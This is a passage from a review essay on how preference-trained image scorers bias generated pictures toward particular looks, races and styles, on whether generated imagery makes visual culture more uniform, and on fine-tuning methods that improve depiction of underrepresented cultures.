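Tuning pictures for the same score doesn't have to make them alike. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) tuned the noise for one score at a time and compared pictures from eight starting points for each of 100 prompts. At least 97.7% of the variation between them remained. However, tuning for an aesthetic score raised that score by only about 0.06 points, so the effect was small. Eight portraits can also all become prettier and still differ from one another.

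Changing the weights seems riskier. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that generators tuned this way tend to produce a narrow range of pictures, because the reward model scores each picture separately and can't detect when they are alike. Its remedy is to cluster the pictures for each prompt and give a bonus to those in small clusters. Krea had the same problem with the language model that expands users' prompts. It had to keep rewarding variety throughout training, because the pictures quickly became more alike when that reward was too small.

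### Changes to race and clothing

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO with three fast generators and several scorers to study what else changes when a score goes up. One set of harmless prompts named a person's race and sex, for example a Black woman holding a mobile phone. Optimising for PickScore, which learned from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's visitors, raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women. This would matter more to users who expect modest clothing, one of the things *Fanar 2.0* checks for, although the result isn't cultural in itself.

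Another experiment left race out of the prompt, as in "a photo of a doctor". The researchers searched for starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman for that prompt, then adjusted it to raise the picture's score. They judged the person's race before and after by comparing the picture's CLIP embedding with photographs of people who had stated their race. With HPS, the scorer from Wu and colleagues, 89.2% of the non-white people in the pictures became white. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, while white people overwhelmingly stayed white.

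The researchers deliberately chose starting noise that gave an unusual picture, since these generators seldom draw an Asian woman for "a doctor". Almost any change to that noise might have returned the picture to the default. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-white people mostly remained non-white, so the scores seem responsible for much of the change.

The scorers also differed in how they ranked pictures that were nearly identical except for the person's race or sex. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even with prompts such as "dishonest". The raters behind both were probably mostly Chinese, so the bias more likely came from the pictures they had to choose from, or from the web data used to train the networks underlying the scorers, than from raters favouring faces like their own. Recruiting raters in Asia doesn't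 seem to guarantee that a scorer treats Asian faces well.

Race is still only a rough stand-in for culture. A white doctor could be Polish or Argentine. The experiment also did not measure whether the hospital around the doctor changed.

### Attractive faces and leaderboards

Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces, half of which were photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked them by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Among the photographs, both groups tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording, so the question developers ask raters affects what a scorer learns.

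The researchers then simulated a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how likely each side is to win. When they set attractive generated faces against less attractive photographs, the generated faces led by about 124 points, enough to win roughly 67% of comparisons. When they set more attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only about 12 points. The difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in the second contest (10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 34 in the first). Because the researchers constructed these contests, the results show how a public leaderboard could go wrong but don't measure how far any real one has.

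Four of the five preference-trained scorers in the study showed the same tendency. On the edited celebrity faces, their scores correlated more strongly with attractiveness than with any other attribute, at 0.49 to 0.68. ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness was 0.30, perhaps because its raters' instructions put less weight on personal taste. HPSv3's scores for unedited photographs also correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35.

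Most of this concerns looks, age and sex rather than culture. After tuning, the faces became younger and more often female. In one experiment, tuning a face generator on PickScore also often turned non-white faces white. This agrees with Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding, though they used a different scorer. Their results for sex were the opposite, with more than 39% of women becoming men under ImageReward. Their prompts named occupations, while Mannering and colleagues mostly asked for faces, so which images score well seems to depend on the subject.

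### The case for a common standard

Most people who ask for a picture of a dog probably want an attractive one, but few will say so in the prompt. A default that pleases most people saves them the trouble. An average can also predict a good deal about individuals' tastes. In *XPASS-VIS*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a group's pooled ratings, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of people outside the group. Models adjusted to each of those people did only slightly better, at 0.47.

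The remaining argument is that anyone with a different taste can ask for something else. Guo and colleagues tested this with 300 captions of everyday photographs. A language model rewrote each caption to request two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Ten generators drew both versions. Another model, which agreed well with human reviewers, decided which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. The researchers then checked how often each scorer, given the rewritten prompt, chose the same picture:

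| Scorer | Trained on people's preferences? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, which only measure how well a picture matches a text, handled the same prompts well, so difficulty in reading the prompts doesn't explain HPSv3's result. Similarly, when the prompt called for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version above the happy one only 19% of the time.

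Whether a generator follows such requests depends on how its developers tuned it. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 dev tuned further on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Mannering and colleagues gave one generator the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1 raised the predicted attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1.

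But the argument does not hold for every generator. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore did not significantly reduce how often it followed the rewritten prompts, and Google's Nano Banana followed them well. Asking for disliked qualities lowered the HPSv3 score of Nano Banana's pictures by 9.4 points on average, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1 dev and 1.1 for DanceFlux. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, and they cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as proof that a model can do so and still follow requests for disliked qualities.

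Even where users can get other styles by asking for them, people with less common tastes must describe what they want every time. Guo and colleagues also argue that users will gradually adapt to the majority's taste when a product keeps returning polished pictures. That is plausible, but they tested models, not users.

Their results on art have limited relevance to culture because none of the tests compared cultures. About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would place them tenth of twelve on the scorer's own leaderboard of image generators. The comparison is loose because the generators drew pictures for set prompts, while a model captioned the paintings afterwards. The paintings ranged from the Renaissance to Minimalism, so the low scores applied to much of the Western canon. Another test used 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise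 unconventional photographs from AVA. HPSv3 scored clean generated pictures of the same subjects 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the unconventional style.

### Predicting disagreement and scoring for groups

The smallest change to a scorer is to have it predict how widely ratings will spread. In the example with equal groups, the standard deviation is 3 for pictures A and B and 0 for C. A scorer that predicted this would mark A and B as pictures that some people love. HPSv3 already predicts a range, but Guo and colleagues object that it still models a general preference. Developers also need several ratings for each image, and they would know that opinions differ but not which user would prefer A.

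A developer could instead train one scorer per group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists the difficulties with this: people's preferences change, it may be unclear who belongs to which group, and small groups have few ratings while large ones hide differences among their members. The paper recommends a small set of scorers, each fitting a consistent part of people's preferences.

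*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies what happens when a generator is repeatedly retrained on its own selected output. If one scorer makes the selection with probability $q$ and a second makes it otherwise, the generator settles on a mixture of their preferences in about those proportions. Experiments with tiny pictures of animals and vehicles tested combinations of PickScore, ImageReward and LAP. When LAP was left out, the variety in LAP scores fell to roughly the level reached with a single scorer. Combining scorers therefore protects variety mainly in the qualities they measure, and a tradition that none of them rates highly could still disappear.

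Variety alone doesn't please people either. If a system gave everyone A half the time and B half the time, each group's average rating would be 6, below the compromise picture's 6.5. If it showed both pictures and let users choose, each group could pick the one it rates 9.

### Learning one person's taste

Hayashi and colleagues' dataset contains 87,836 ratings of artworks, fashion photographs and landscapes by 129 people. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.19 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When people rated the same picture twice, their two ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. Much of the disagreement between raters therefore reflected lasting differences in taste. Each personal scorer learned first from other people's ratings, then from 100 ratings by the person in question. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

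| Subject | GPT-5.4, told about the person | Model of average taste | Personal scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Fashion | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Landscapes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The personal scorer did better at predicting the actual marks, which also depend on how strictly each person uses the scale. On a measure that reflects this strictness, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This gain helps little in choosing between two pictures, where only the order matters.

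The ratings take a long time to collect. Each person spent about 15 hours on roughly 650 items, so 100 ratings would take more than two hours at that pace, though that time included answering nine questions about their emotions for every item. Ratings of one subject were only partly useful for predicting ratings of another. When the scorer had no ratings of the new subject, the best method reached a correlation of 0.28.

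Of the 129 raters, 67.4% were Japanese and 31.8% Chinese, and most had a university degree. The dataset helps offset the reliance on Western raters and shows that low agreement isn't limited to them. But it can't show how well a personal scorer would work for someone in Ghana or Peru, whose 100 ratings would have to correct a model that started from East Asian taste.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports that a personal scorer trained on the PAM∃LA dataset predicted both new users' ratings and average ratings better than LAP, ImageReward and HPSv3. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on PAM∃LA's ratings, which the older scorers had not done.

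Other methods try to work with fewer ratings. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) has a model write down the likely reasons for a user's past choices and use those reasons to judge new pictures, without training on each user. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Model* (2025) learns from pictures a user liked and disliked, and uses those preferences to adjust the image generator's starting noise.

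*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) gives each user a personal mixture of existing scores:

$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u\cdot r(c,x)$$

where $r(c,x)$ is a list of scores for the picture $x$ and caption $c$, and $\lambda_u$ holds the user's weights. It predicted about 90% of choices correctly. But the users were simulated, and a formula of exactly this form had produced their choices, so the test shows only that the method can recover such weights. A real user's taste may depend on something that none of the scores measures.

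### Separate controls

Developers can also split the score into attributes and let users set them. AttriCtrl, which Guo and colleagues discuss, gives separate control over qualities such as brightness, detail and realism. A user can then ask for a darker picture without accepting the scorer's other preferences. But AttriCtrl covers few attributes and has no setting for deliberate ugliness. In conference slides for the same study, Guo proposes a control for how strongly general preferences apply.

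Mannering and colleagues predicted each face's attractiveness and then adjusted the image's score to depend on it as little as possible. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The method relies on a model that learned to predict attractiveness from particular raters' ideas of beauty.

### Vision-language models as judges

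A general vision-language model has seen pictures and text from many countries, so it might judge culturally ambiguous pictures more fairly than a scorer trained on one rater pool. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones. The study used 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half with American content and half with Chinese. Five American and five Chinese annotators who knew both cultures answered a question about each picture on a five-point scale. The questions concerned quality and appropriateness more than beauty. For example, food from a convenience store suggests low quality to many Americans but a fresh, reliable meal to many people in China.

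The American and Chinese annotators each agreed well within their own group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The models' ratings differed from the Americans' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03. The models were closer to the Chinese annotators only on the Chinese pictures, where they differed from the Americans by 1.83 and from the Chinese annotators by 0.94. On the American pictures they were slightly closer to the Americans, differing from them by 0.87 and from the Chinese annotators by 1.10.

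The main reason was that the models rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, so they were closer to the ratings of whichever group was more generous. Lee and colleagues had chosen many of the items because the two groups disagreed about them, and the Chinese annotators usually rated those items higher. The results therefore don't show that vision-language models favour Chinese taste in general. On pictures that Americans rated higher, the models' ratings might well be closer to the Americans'.

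Telling a model to answer as an American helped a little, but even then most models stayed closer to the Chinese ratings of Chinese pictures. Showing them five rated examples slightly increased their tilt toward the Chinese ratings, whichever group had done the rating. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points. In Hayashi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash all predicted individual taste less well than the model of average taste, even when given a description of the person. These three models had no examples of that person's ratings, which might have helped.

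Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. In their data, a model could match one group's judgments closely and the other's poorly, and a single figure for agreement with "humans" would hide this.

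## Is generated imagery making the world's visual culture more alike?

If people everywhere use the same few generators, their pictures may come to look the same. This worry combines four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| One generator's pictures are alike | Its pictures for many different requests |
| People who use generators make more similar work | Work by users and by similar people who don't use them |
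| Generated pictures change viewers' taste or judgment | Judgments by people who have seen different pictures |
| The images available online are becoming less varied | Representative samples of online images from different years and countries |

Pictures can also become more alike without becoming more Western, so each comparison has to record what they are becoming more like.

### A generator and a describer in a loop

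The best-known evidence that one system's pictures converge comes from *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, the vision-language model LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers started from 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each one for 100 rounds at each of seven settings of "temperature", which controls how random the descriptions are, for a total of 700 runs.

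One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Hintze and colleagues call the kinds of pictures the runs ended with "visual elevator music". Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and rustic villages.

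The count of 12 is less reliable than it sounds, because the clustering method divides any collection into groups, with the number set by a rule of thumb. Applied to each temperature separately, the same rule mostly gave 15 to 20 clusters, which would be impossible if there were only 12 endpoints overall. The images are better evidence of convergence. Among the 100 final images at one temperature, a bridge, a lone tree and a room with three tall windows all appeared repeatedly.

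The convergence also appeared when the researchers combined four generators with four describers. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from round to round, and the choice of generator only 0.2%. Some of the drift may therefore come from how models describe images.

A closed loop exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. A fifty-word description can't cover everything in a picture, so the generator fills the gaps with its defaults, and the describer then includes those defaults in the next description. Neither model has access to the original prompt. If an unusual detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving $n$ rounds is $0.95^n$, which is 36% after 20 rounds and 0.6% after 100. In ordinary use, a person who notices that the prime minister has disappeared can put him back. The instruction to describe each image "in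 vivid, artistic terms" may also have encouraged the storms and dramatic light.

Human guidance also affects individual images. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 people rated generated images as more creative when the model used human ideas than when it ran with little human guidance.

Some drift remains when people take part. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 images from Artbreeder, where users remix one another's generated pictures, starting from a single image each day. The pictures moved towards shared themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, but the measured effects were tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in time lowered a picture's novelty by 0.01 standard deviations, while the same increase in its source picture's novelty raised it by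 0.46. Youngblood and colleagues also write that images became simpler as chains of remixes grew longer, although their table shows a very small direct effect in the opposite direction.

Of the 12 motifs, Gothic cathedrals are certainly Western, but sport, food, city lights and dramatic landscapes occur everywhere, and the labels don't specify whether a village is in Tuscany or Yunnan. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too much stock photography and tourist imagery, which would fit nearly all the motifs, but they did not test this. Running the loop with models trained mainly on Chinese images and captions would help show which motifs depend on where the training pictures came from. If temples replaced the cathedrals but the lighthouses stayed, the cathedrals would reflect the pictures' origin, while the lighthouses would reflect what photographers like to shoot.

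### Artists and their prompts

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 members of an art-sharing site, comparing members who took up image generators with members who had not. Adopters posted more, and the share of views of their work that earned a "favourite" rose from about 2% to 3%. The subjects of their pictures became more alike on average, though the most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. In visual style, both the average work and the most unusual work became less novel.

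The decline in stylistic novelty is the more relevant result for aesthetics, but it doesn't show which style adopters moved towards. Zhou and Lee suggest that many artists used the same publicly shared, fine-tuned versions of a generator, each built to produce a consistent look. Artists can download a version for ink painting as easily as one for fashion photography.

*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up, covers 31,076 creators and measures only subject matter. It treats the subject of each work as a point in space and draws the smallest convex shape that encloses a group's points. The works at the corners extend the group's range of ideas. After Midjourney appeared, creators who used AI supplied about 2.2% more corner works than comparable non-users. If they had produced only as many pictures as the non-users, they would have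 supplied about 2.1% fewer. An individual AI-assisted picture was therefore less likely to extend the range of ideas, but AI users made enough extra pictures to compensate.

New ideas also came from more people. The most prolific tenth of AI-assisted contributors supplied nearly 35% of the corner works before generators arrived and about 23% by late 2023. However, the measure misses new combinations of familiar things, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in how traditions mix. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art, which might not count as a corner work.

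De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined about six million prompts posted between October 2023 and April 2024 on CivitAI, a site for sharing customised generators. They put the share of repeated prompts at 40–50% throughout, but their monthly counts show a rise from 40% to about 55%. Repetition alone is weak evidence that prompts are converging, because users often rerun a prompt to get another version. When the researchers removed duplicates and allowed for the site's growth, they still found that wording became more formulaic, though topics stayed much the same. Prompts that shared more words also produced more similar pictures.

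One typical prompt formula combines "1 girl", glossy lips and a seductive smile, followed by "masterpiece, best quality". This formula is narrow but not obviously Western, since the images that illustrate it come from a generator specialised in anime.

Across creative tasks in general, AI makes people's work slightly more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, finds a difference of 0.334 standard deviations between AI-assisted and unassisted work. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be more typical than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time. Most of the studies concerned text tools, according to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), so the figure is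 weaker evidence about images.

How people use an AI tool affects how much variety they lose. In a large experiment on stories and scientific hypotheses, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen and Singla, 2026) found that variety fell as more people used the same AI agent, but fell less when people worked with it in finer steps or when the agents differed. Skill seems to matter for images. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists produced more divergent ideas than laypeople using the same generator.

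Users may not notice when their work resembles everyone else's. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), 73 graduate students each built a website for a different real business with the AI tool Lovable. Their grades depended partly on avoiding "generic AI aesthetics", yet 64 of the 73 sites fell into six visual groups. In nine recorded sessions, only 3.4% of the students' 440 spoken judgments mentioned originality. The number of groups ranged from three to twelve under other clustering settings. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether sites built by hand would have been more varied.

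### Indian and American writers

None of the studies of artists compares countries, so the closest evidence comes from a study of writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

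The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group had changed, the researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Indian writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards unassisted American writing, and American writing moved 0.12 towards unassisted Indian writing. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, though only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

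A second analysis supports the same conclusion. A classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contained no national dishes or festivals that could reveal the country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Three Indians who received suggestions wrote about sushi, while none did without them, but the share who chose Christmas was similar with and without suggestions (13.9% and 12.5%). The way people described their own festivals changed more. One account of Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with them focused more on family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

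An image generator could have a similar effect, since a user who asks for a Diwali scene and accepts the first result also accepts details that the generator supplied. But the conditions differ, because the writers saw suggestions a few words at a time and could ignore them, while a generator fills in the whole picture at once and often offers several versions. Researchers could test this directly by asking Indian and American designers to make wedding invitations with and without a generator, then checking whether other people could still tell which country each invitation came from.

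### Effects on viewers

Generated faces can change how people judge real ones, at least briefly. Alvero and colleagues followed their audit of attractiveness with an experiment in which 570 American adults assessed job applicants. Some of the applications had ordinary photographs, lightly retouched photographs or generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Every group also saw the same 12 applications, all with photographs of real people, mixed in with the others.

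Participants who had seen the generated faces advanced fewer of those 12 candidates to an interview than participants who had seen only ordinary photographs (72.5% versus 77.4%), and rated the candidates as slightly less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Seeing retouched photographs had no such effect.

The generated faces may have had this effect because they were so attractive, not because a computer made them. The researchers had picked generated faces that earlier raters found very attractive, averaging 5.75 on a seven-point scale, while the ordinary photographs averaged 2.99. The retouching was mild. Photographs of fashion models might have harmed the other candidates just as much, and less polished generated faces might not have harmed them at all.

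The experiment covered one job, one session and one country. It measured viewers' judgments about people, which could return to normal by the next day, but not whether viewers came to prefer a different kind of picture. Testing that would require following viewers in several countries for months. The direction of any change is hard to predict because seeing more of something doesn't always make people like it more. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people preferred typical designs at first but came to prefer unusual ones after repeated exposure.

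There is slightly more evidence of a lasting effect on people who make things. Dolan reports that in a few studies in the meta-analysis, participants' ideas stayed more alike when they later worked without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this finding preliminary.

### Training on generated images

Generated images could also narrow visual culture by becoming training data for later generators. The loop experiment can't show what that retraining would do, because neither model in the loop was retrained during the runs, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) introduces the experiment as pointing to answers.

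Rare content can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a training set includes three pictures of a particular festival, and a generator reproduces the whole set faithfully on average. If the next generator learns from an equally large random sample of the first one's output, that sample has a 5% chance of containing no picture of the festival. Once the festival is gone, no later generator can learn it from generated pictures. Over ten rounds, the chance of loss rises to about 60%. A subject that starts with 30 pictures has less than a 1% chance of disappearing in the same ten rounds.

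Generators also tend to exaggerate imbalances in their data, which makes the loss faster and more predictable. Let $r_t$ be a rare subject's share of the training set after $t$ rounds, relative to its original share. If each generator draws the subject at a fraction $k$ of its share in the training data, and a fraction $\alpha$ of each new training set consists of real images in their original proportions, then

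$$r_t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,k\,r_{t-1},\qquad r_0=1$$

The share shrinks to $k^t$ and eventually to nothing without real images, but settles at $\alpha/\big(1-(1-\alpha)k\big)$ if every round includes them. The table assumes that $k$ is 0.8, so each generator draws the subject a fifth less often than it should.

| Training data in each round | Rare subject's share after ten rounds, relative to the start |
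|---|---|
| Generated images only | 11% |
| 20% real images | 56% |
| 50% real images | 83% |
| All earlier images, plus an equally large new batch of generated ones | 66% and still falling slowly |

Hintze and colleagues write that systems trained on recursively generated data "inevitably lose diversity". In this simple model, a rare subject vanishes only if generated images replace the real ones. Keeping real images in the training data limits the loss if they include the rare subject. Keeping half the data real does not protect Kuba cloth, for example, if the developer filters it out for its low aesthetic score. Other developers avoid the problem by removing generated pictures, as the engineers of MOSS-Image did.

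The size of the risk depends partly on how much of the web's imagery is generated, but representative measurements are hard to find. Studies of single sites mostly measure other things, such as output per creator. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, the median creator using AI had posted five works and the median human artist four. AI creators needed fewer active days to make the same number of works. The CivitAI dataset contains over 6.5 million images from seven months, but nearly everyone goes to that site for generated pictures, and neither its size nor the Pixiv figures can be used to estimate the share of generated images across the web.

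Adding generated images, even in large numbers, wouldn't delete older ones. If a collection of 10 million pictures includes 1,000 of Kuba cloth, adding 10 million generated pictures that show none would halve the cloth's share but leave all 1,000 in place. A person browsing or a developer sampling at random would come across them less often, but this would matter much less to someone searching for Kuba cloth by name.

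### Styles that spread without AI

Visual styles were spreading around the world long before image generators. Hollywood films, fashion magazines and stock-photo libraries carried the same lighting, poses and interiors to many countries. Websites also grew more alike after 2007, according to a study of sites from 2003 to 2019 that Boussioux and colleagues describe. The study attributed part of the change to shared code libraries and the need to design for mobile phones. A comparison of images from 2020 and 2026 would therefore need to account for this existing trend.

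Variety within a country can also grow while the differences between countries shrink. If poster designers in Nairobi and Oslo can all use manga, Bauhaus lettering and kanga patterns instead of a single style, each city's posters become more varied, but it becomes harder to tell which city a poster came from. Whether this is a loss depends on which kind of variety one values.

Generators also make local work cheaper. A small theatre in Accra can illustrate a play without paying for a photographer or settling for an American stock picture. Results from Zhou and colleagues give this some support. The range of subjects began to widen faster after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which users could adapt to niche subjects, but not after the release of Midjourney, which lacked that option. Other tools appeared at about the same time, so the timing is only suggestive. The benefit is smallest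 for groups such as the Rohingya, whom generators have failed to draw recognisably.

The style that spreads need not be Western. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within days users were redrawing family photographs and internet memes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that made *Spirited Away*. For a few weeks, many pictures on social media had the same soft colours and rounded faces. This was homogenization towards a Japanese look, although the families and living rooms in the pictures were still the users' own. Ghibli had an advantage because its films already had fans all over the world who knew what to ask for. Few people outside Ghana could name a Ghanaian illustrator in a prompt, and a generator might not recognise the name if they did.

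## Which technical remedies improve the depiction of underrepresented cultures?

A developer whose generator depicts Ghanaian subjects poorly can change its training data, fine-tune it afterwards, improve the prompt, or change how it turns noise into pictures. Changes made earlier in development affect more of the model and usually cost more. Smith and colleagues, whose survey mostly concerns demographic bias, call prompt edits a superficial patch because they leave the model's associations unchanged. They also note that full retraining is often too expensive.

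### Global data first, English data last

Pouget and colleagues also tried training models on global data with translated captions first, then switching to English data at the end. They wanted to keep the ImageNet advantage of English-only data while losing less knowledge of the world's landmarks.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global for five-sixths of training, then English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
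| English for five-sixths of training, then global | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Equal mix throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| Global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |

Finishing training on English data preserved the ImageNet score but kept only 2.1 of the 5.6 points that global data had added on landmarks. The equal mix kept 4.5 of those points and lost only 0.7 on ImageNet, which seems a better trade-off. However, a new mix means training a new model from scratch, which costs more than 12 times as much as a short final stage. Only developers who already have a model trained on global data can make that saving. Starting from an English-only model and adding global data at the end gives the results in the third row, which are worse than the equal mix on both tests.

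Nobody seems to have tested this order of training on an image generator, though multilingual training itself is feasible. AltDiffusion and early versions of Kandinsky are multilingual, and *NeoBabel* (2025) presents a generator that takes prompts in six languages directly instead of translating them into English.

In the recognition tests, the last dataset largely determined the results once the final training stage exceeded about 100,000 steps. Finishing a generator's training on English data could therefore backfire by restoring the American kitchen as the default, even if the generator could still draw a Ghanaian one on request.

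### Fine-tuning away from the model's own clichés

Fine-tuning needs far less data. For the method in *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) recruited at least five people for each of China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, all of whom had lived in the country for at least five years. Each person contributed 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own photographs or ones they had found online. This produced 134 to 189 pictures per country, covering subjects such as traditional and modern food, clothing, buildings and festivals.

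With so few pictures, a model can easily memorise them instead of learning anything general. SCoFT tries to prevent this and also uses the original model's mistakes as examples of what to avoid:

1. Add noise to a contributed photograph and train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove it, given the contributor's caption. Only a small LoRA adapter changes.
2. Have another model write a plainer caption for the photograph. Penalise the generator if its predictions for the two captions differ much, so that it doesn't tie one detailed caption to one photograph.
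3. At every tenth training step, let the generator turn the noisy photograph into a finished picture. Starting from the photograph keeps its pose and layout.
4. Have the original Stable Diffusion draw five versions of the scene with the same layout, from the plain caption plus words such as "in Korea". Discard any that closely resemble the photograph.
5. Adjust the adapter so that the finished picture moves closer to the photograph and further from the original model's versions.

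The fifth step minimises

$$\max\big(d(\hat x,x^{+})-\lambda\,d(\hat x,x^{-})+m,\;0\big)$$

where $\hat x$ is the finished picture, $x^{+}$ the photograph and $x^{-}$ a version by the original model. The distance $d$ compares features such as objects and shapes rather than individual pixels, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push away from the old version, and $m$ is a safety margin. Because the pictures share a layout, most of the remaining differences should be in how the clothes, buildings and objects look. Nobody has to write a list of the model's clichés.

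In the trial, 51 people with experience of the five countries compared pictures from the original model and three fine-tuned versions, ranking them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). They made 766 comparisons in total.

| Average rank for | Original model | Full SCoFT |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the description | 3.09 | 1.83 |
| Cultural representation | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| Absence of stereotypes | 2.98 | 1.91 |
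| Absence of offence | 3.07 | 1.78 |

Pushing the model away from its old pictures accounts for only part of SCoFT's improvement. Participants found the simplest fine-tuned version, which lacks this push, less offensive than the original model 63% of the time, and full SCoFT less offensive than an otherwise identical version without the push 62% of the time. The trial didn't include ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs, so it is unclear how much SCoFT's additions to ordinary fine-tuning help overall. Participants also only ranked the four pictures against each other, so even the top-ranked one could have been stereotyped.

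Training took about two and a half hours per country on a single graphics processor. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell slightly from 0.813 to 0.799, although participants thought the match had improved.

### Larger datasets and smaller adapters

Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, adapted Kandinsky 3.1, a generator from the Russian company Sber, on a much larger scale. They listed about 8,000 people, objects, films, dishes and other items from Russian and Soviet culture, searched for pictures of them in Russian, and filtered the results by hand. Automatic captions were often wrong. One described a painting of 1930s Moscow as an impressionist street scene without naming the artist or the city. Correcting such a caption took 5.2 minutes on average, while writing a new one took 4.5, so people wrote all of the roughly 200,000 captions,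 which would take about 15,000 hours at that pace. Training used 416 graphics processors.

Twelve people compared the models' images for 120 prompts. They clearly preferred the adapted model to Kandinsky 2.2, Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL and a rival Russian model, and rated it about equal to DALL-E 3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the dataset, because the models also differ in other ways. The paper compares Kandinsky 3.1 before and after the adaptation only through sample pictures.

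Two of the project's problems would affect similar efforts elsewhere. The project translated its captions into English for training, which often turned "cosmonaut" into "astronaut", and the model drew cosmonauts with American flags. The filtering rules also accepted pictures with elements from other peoples of the former Soviet Union. Evaluators from Kazakhstan had complained about Russian elements in pictures of their country, and a dataset filtered this loosely could make that confusion worse.

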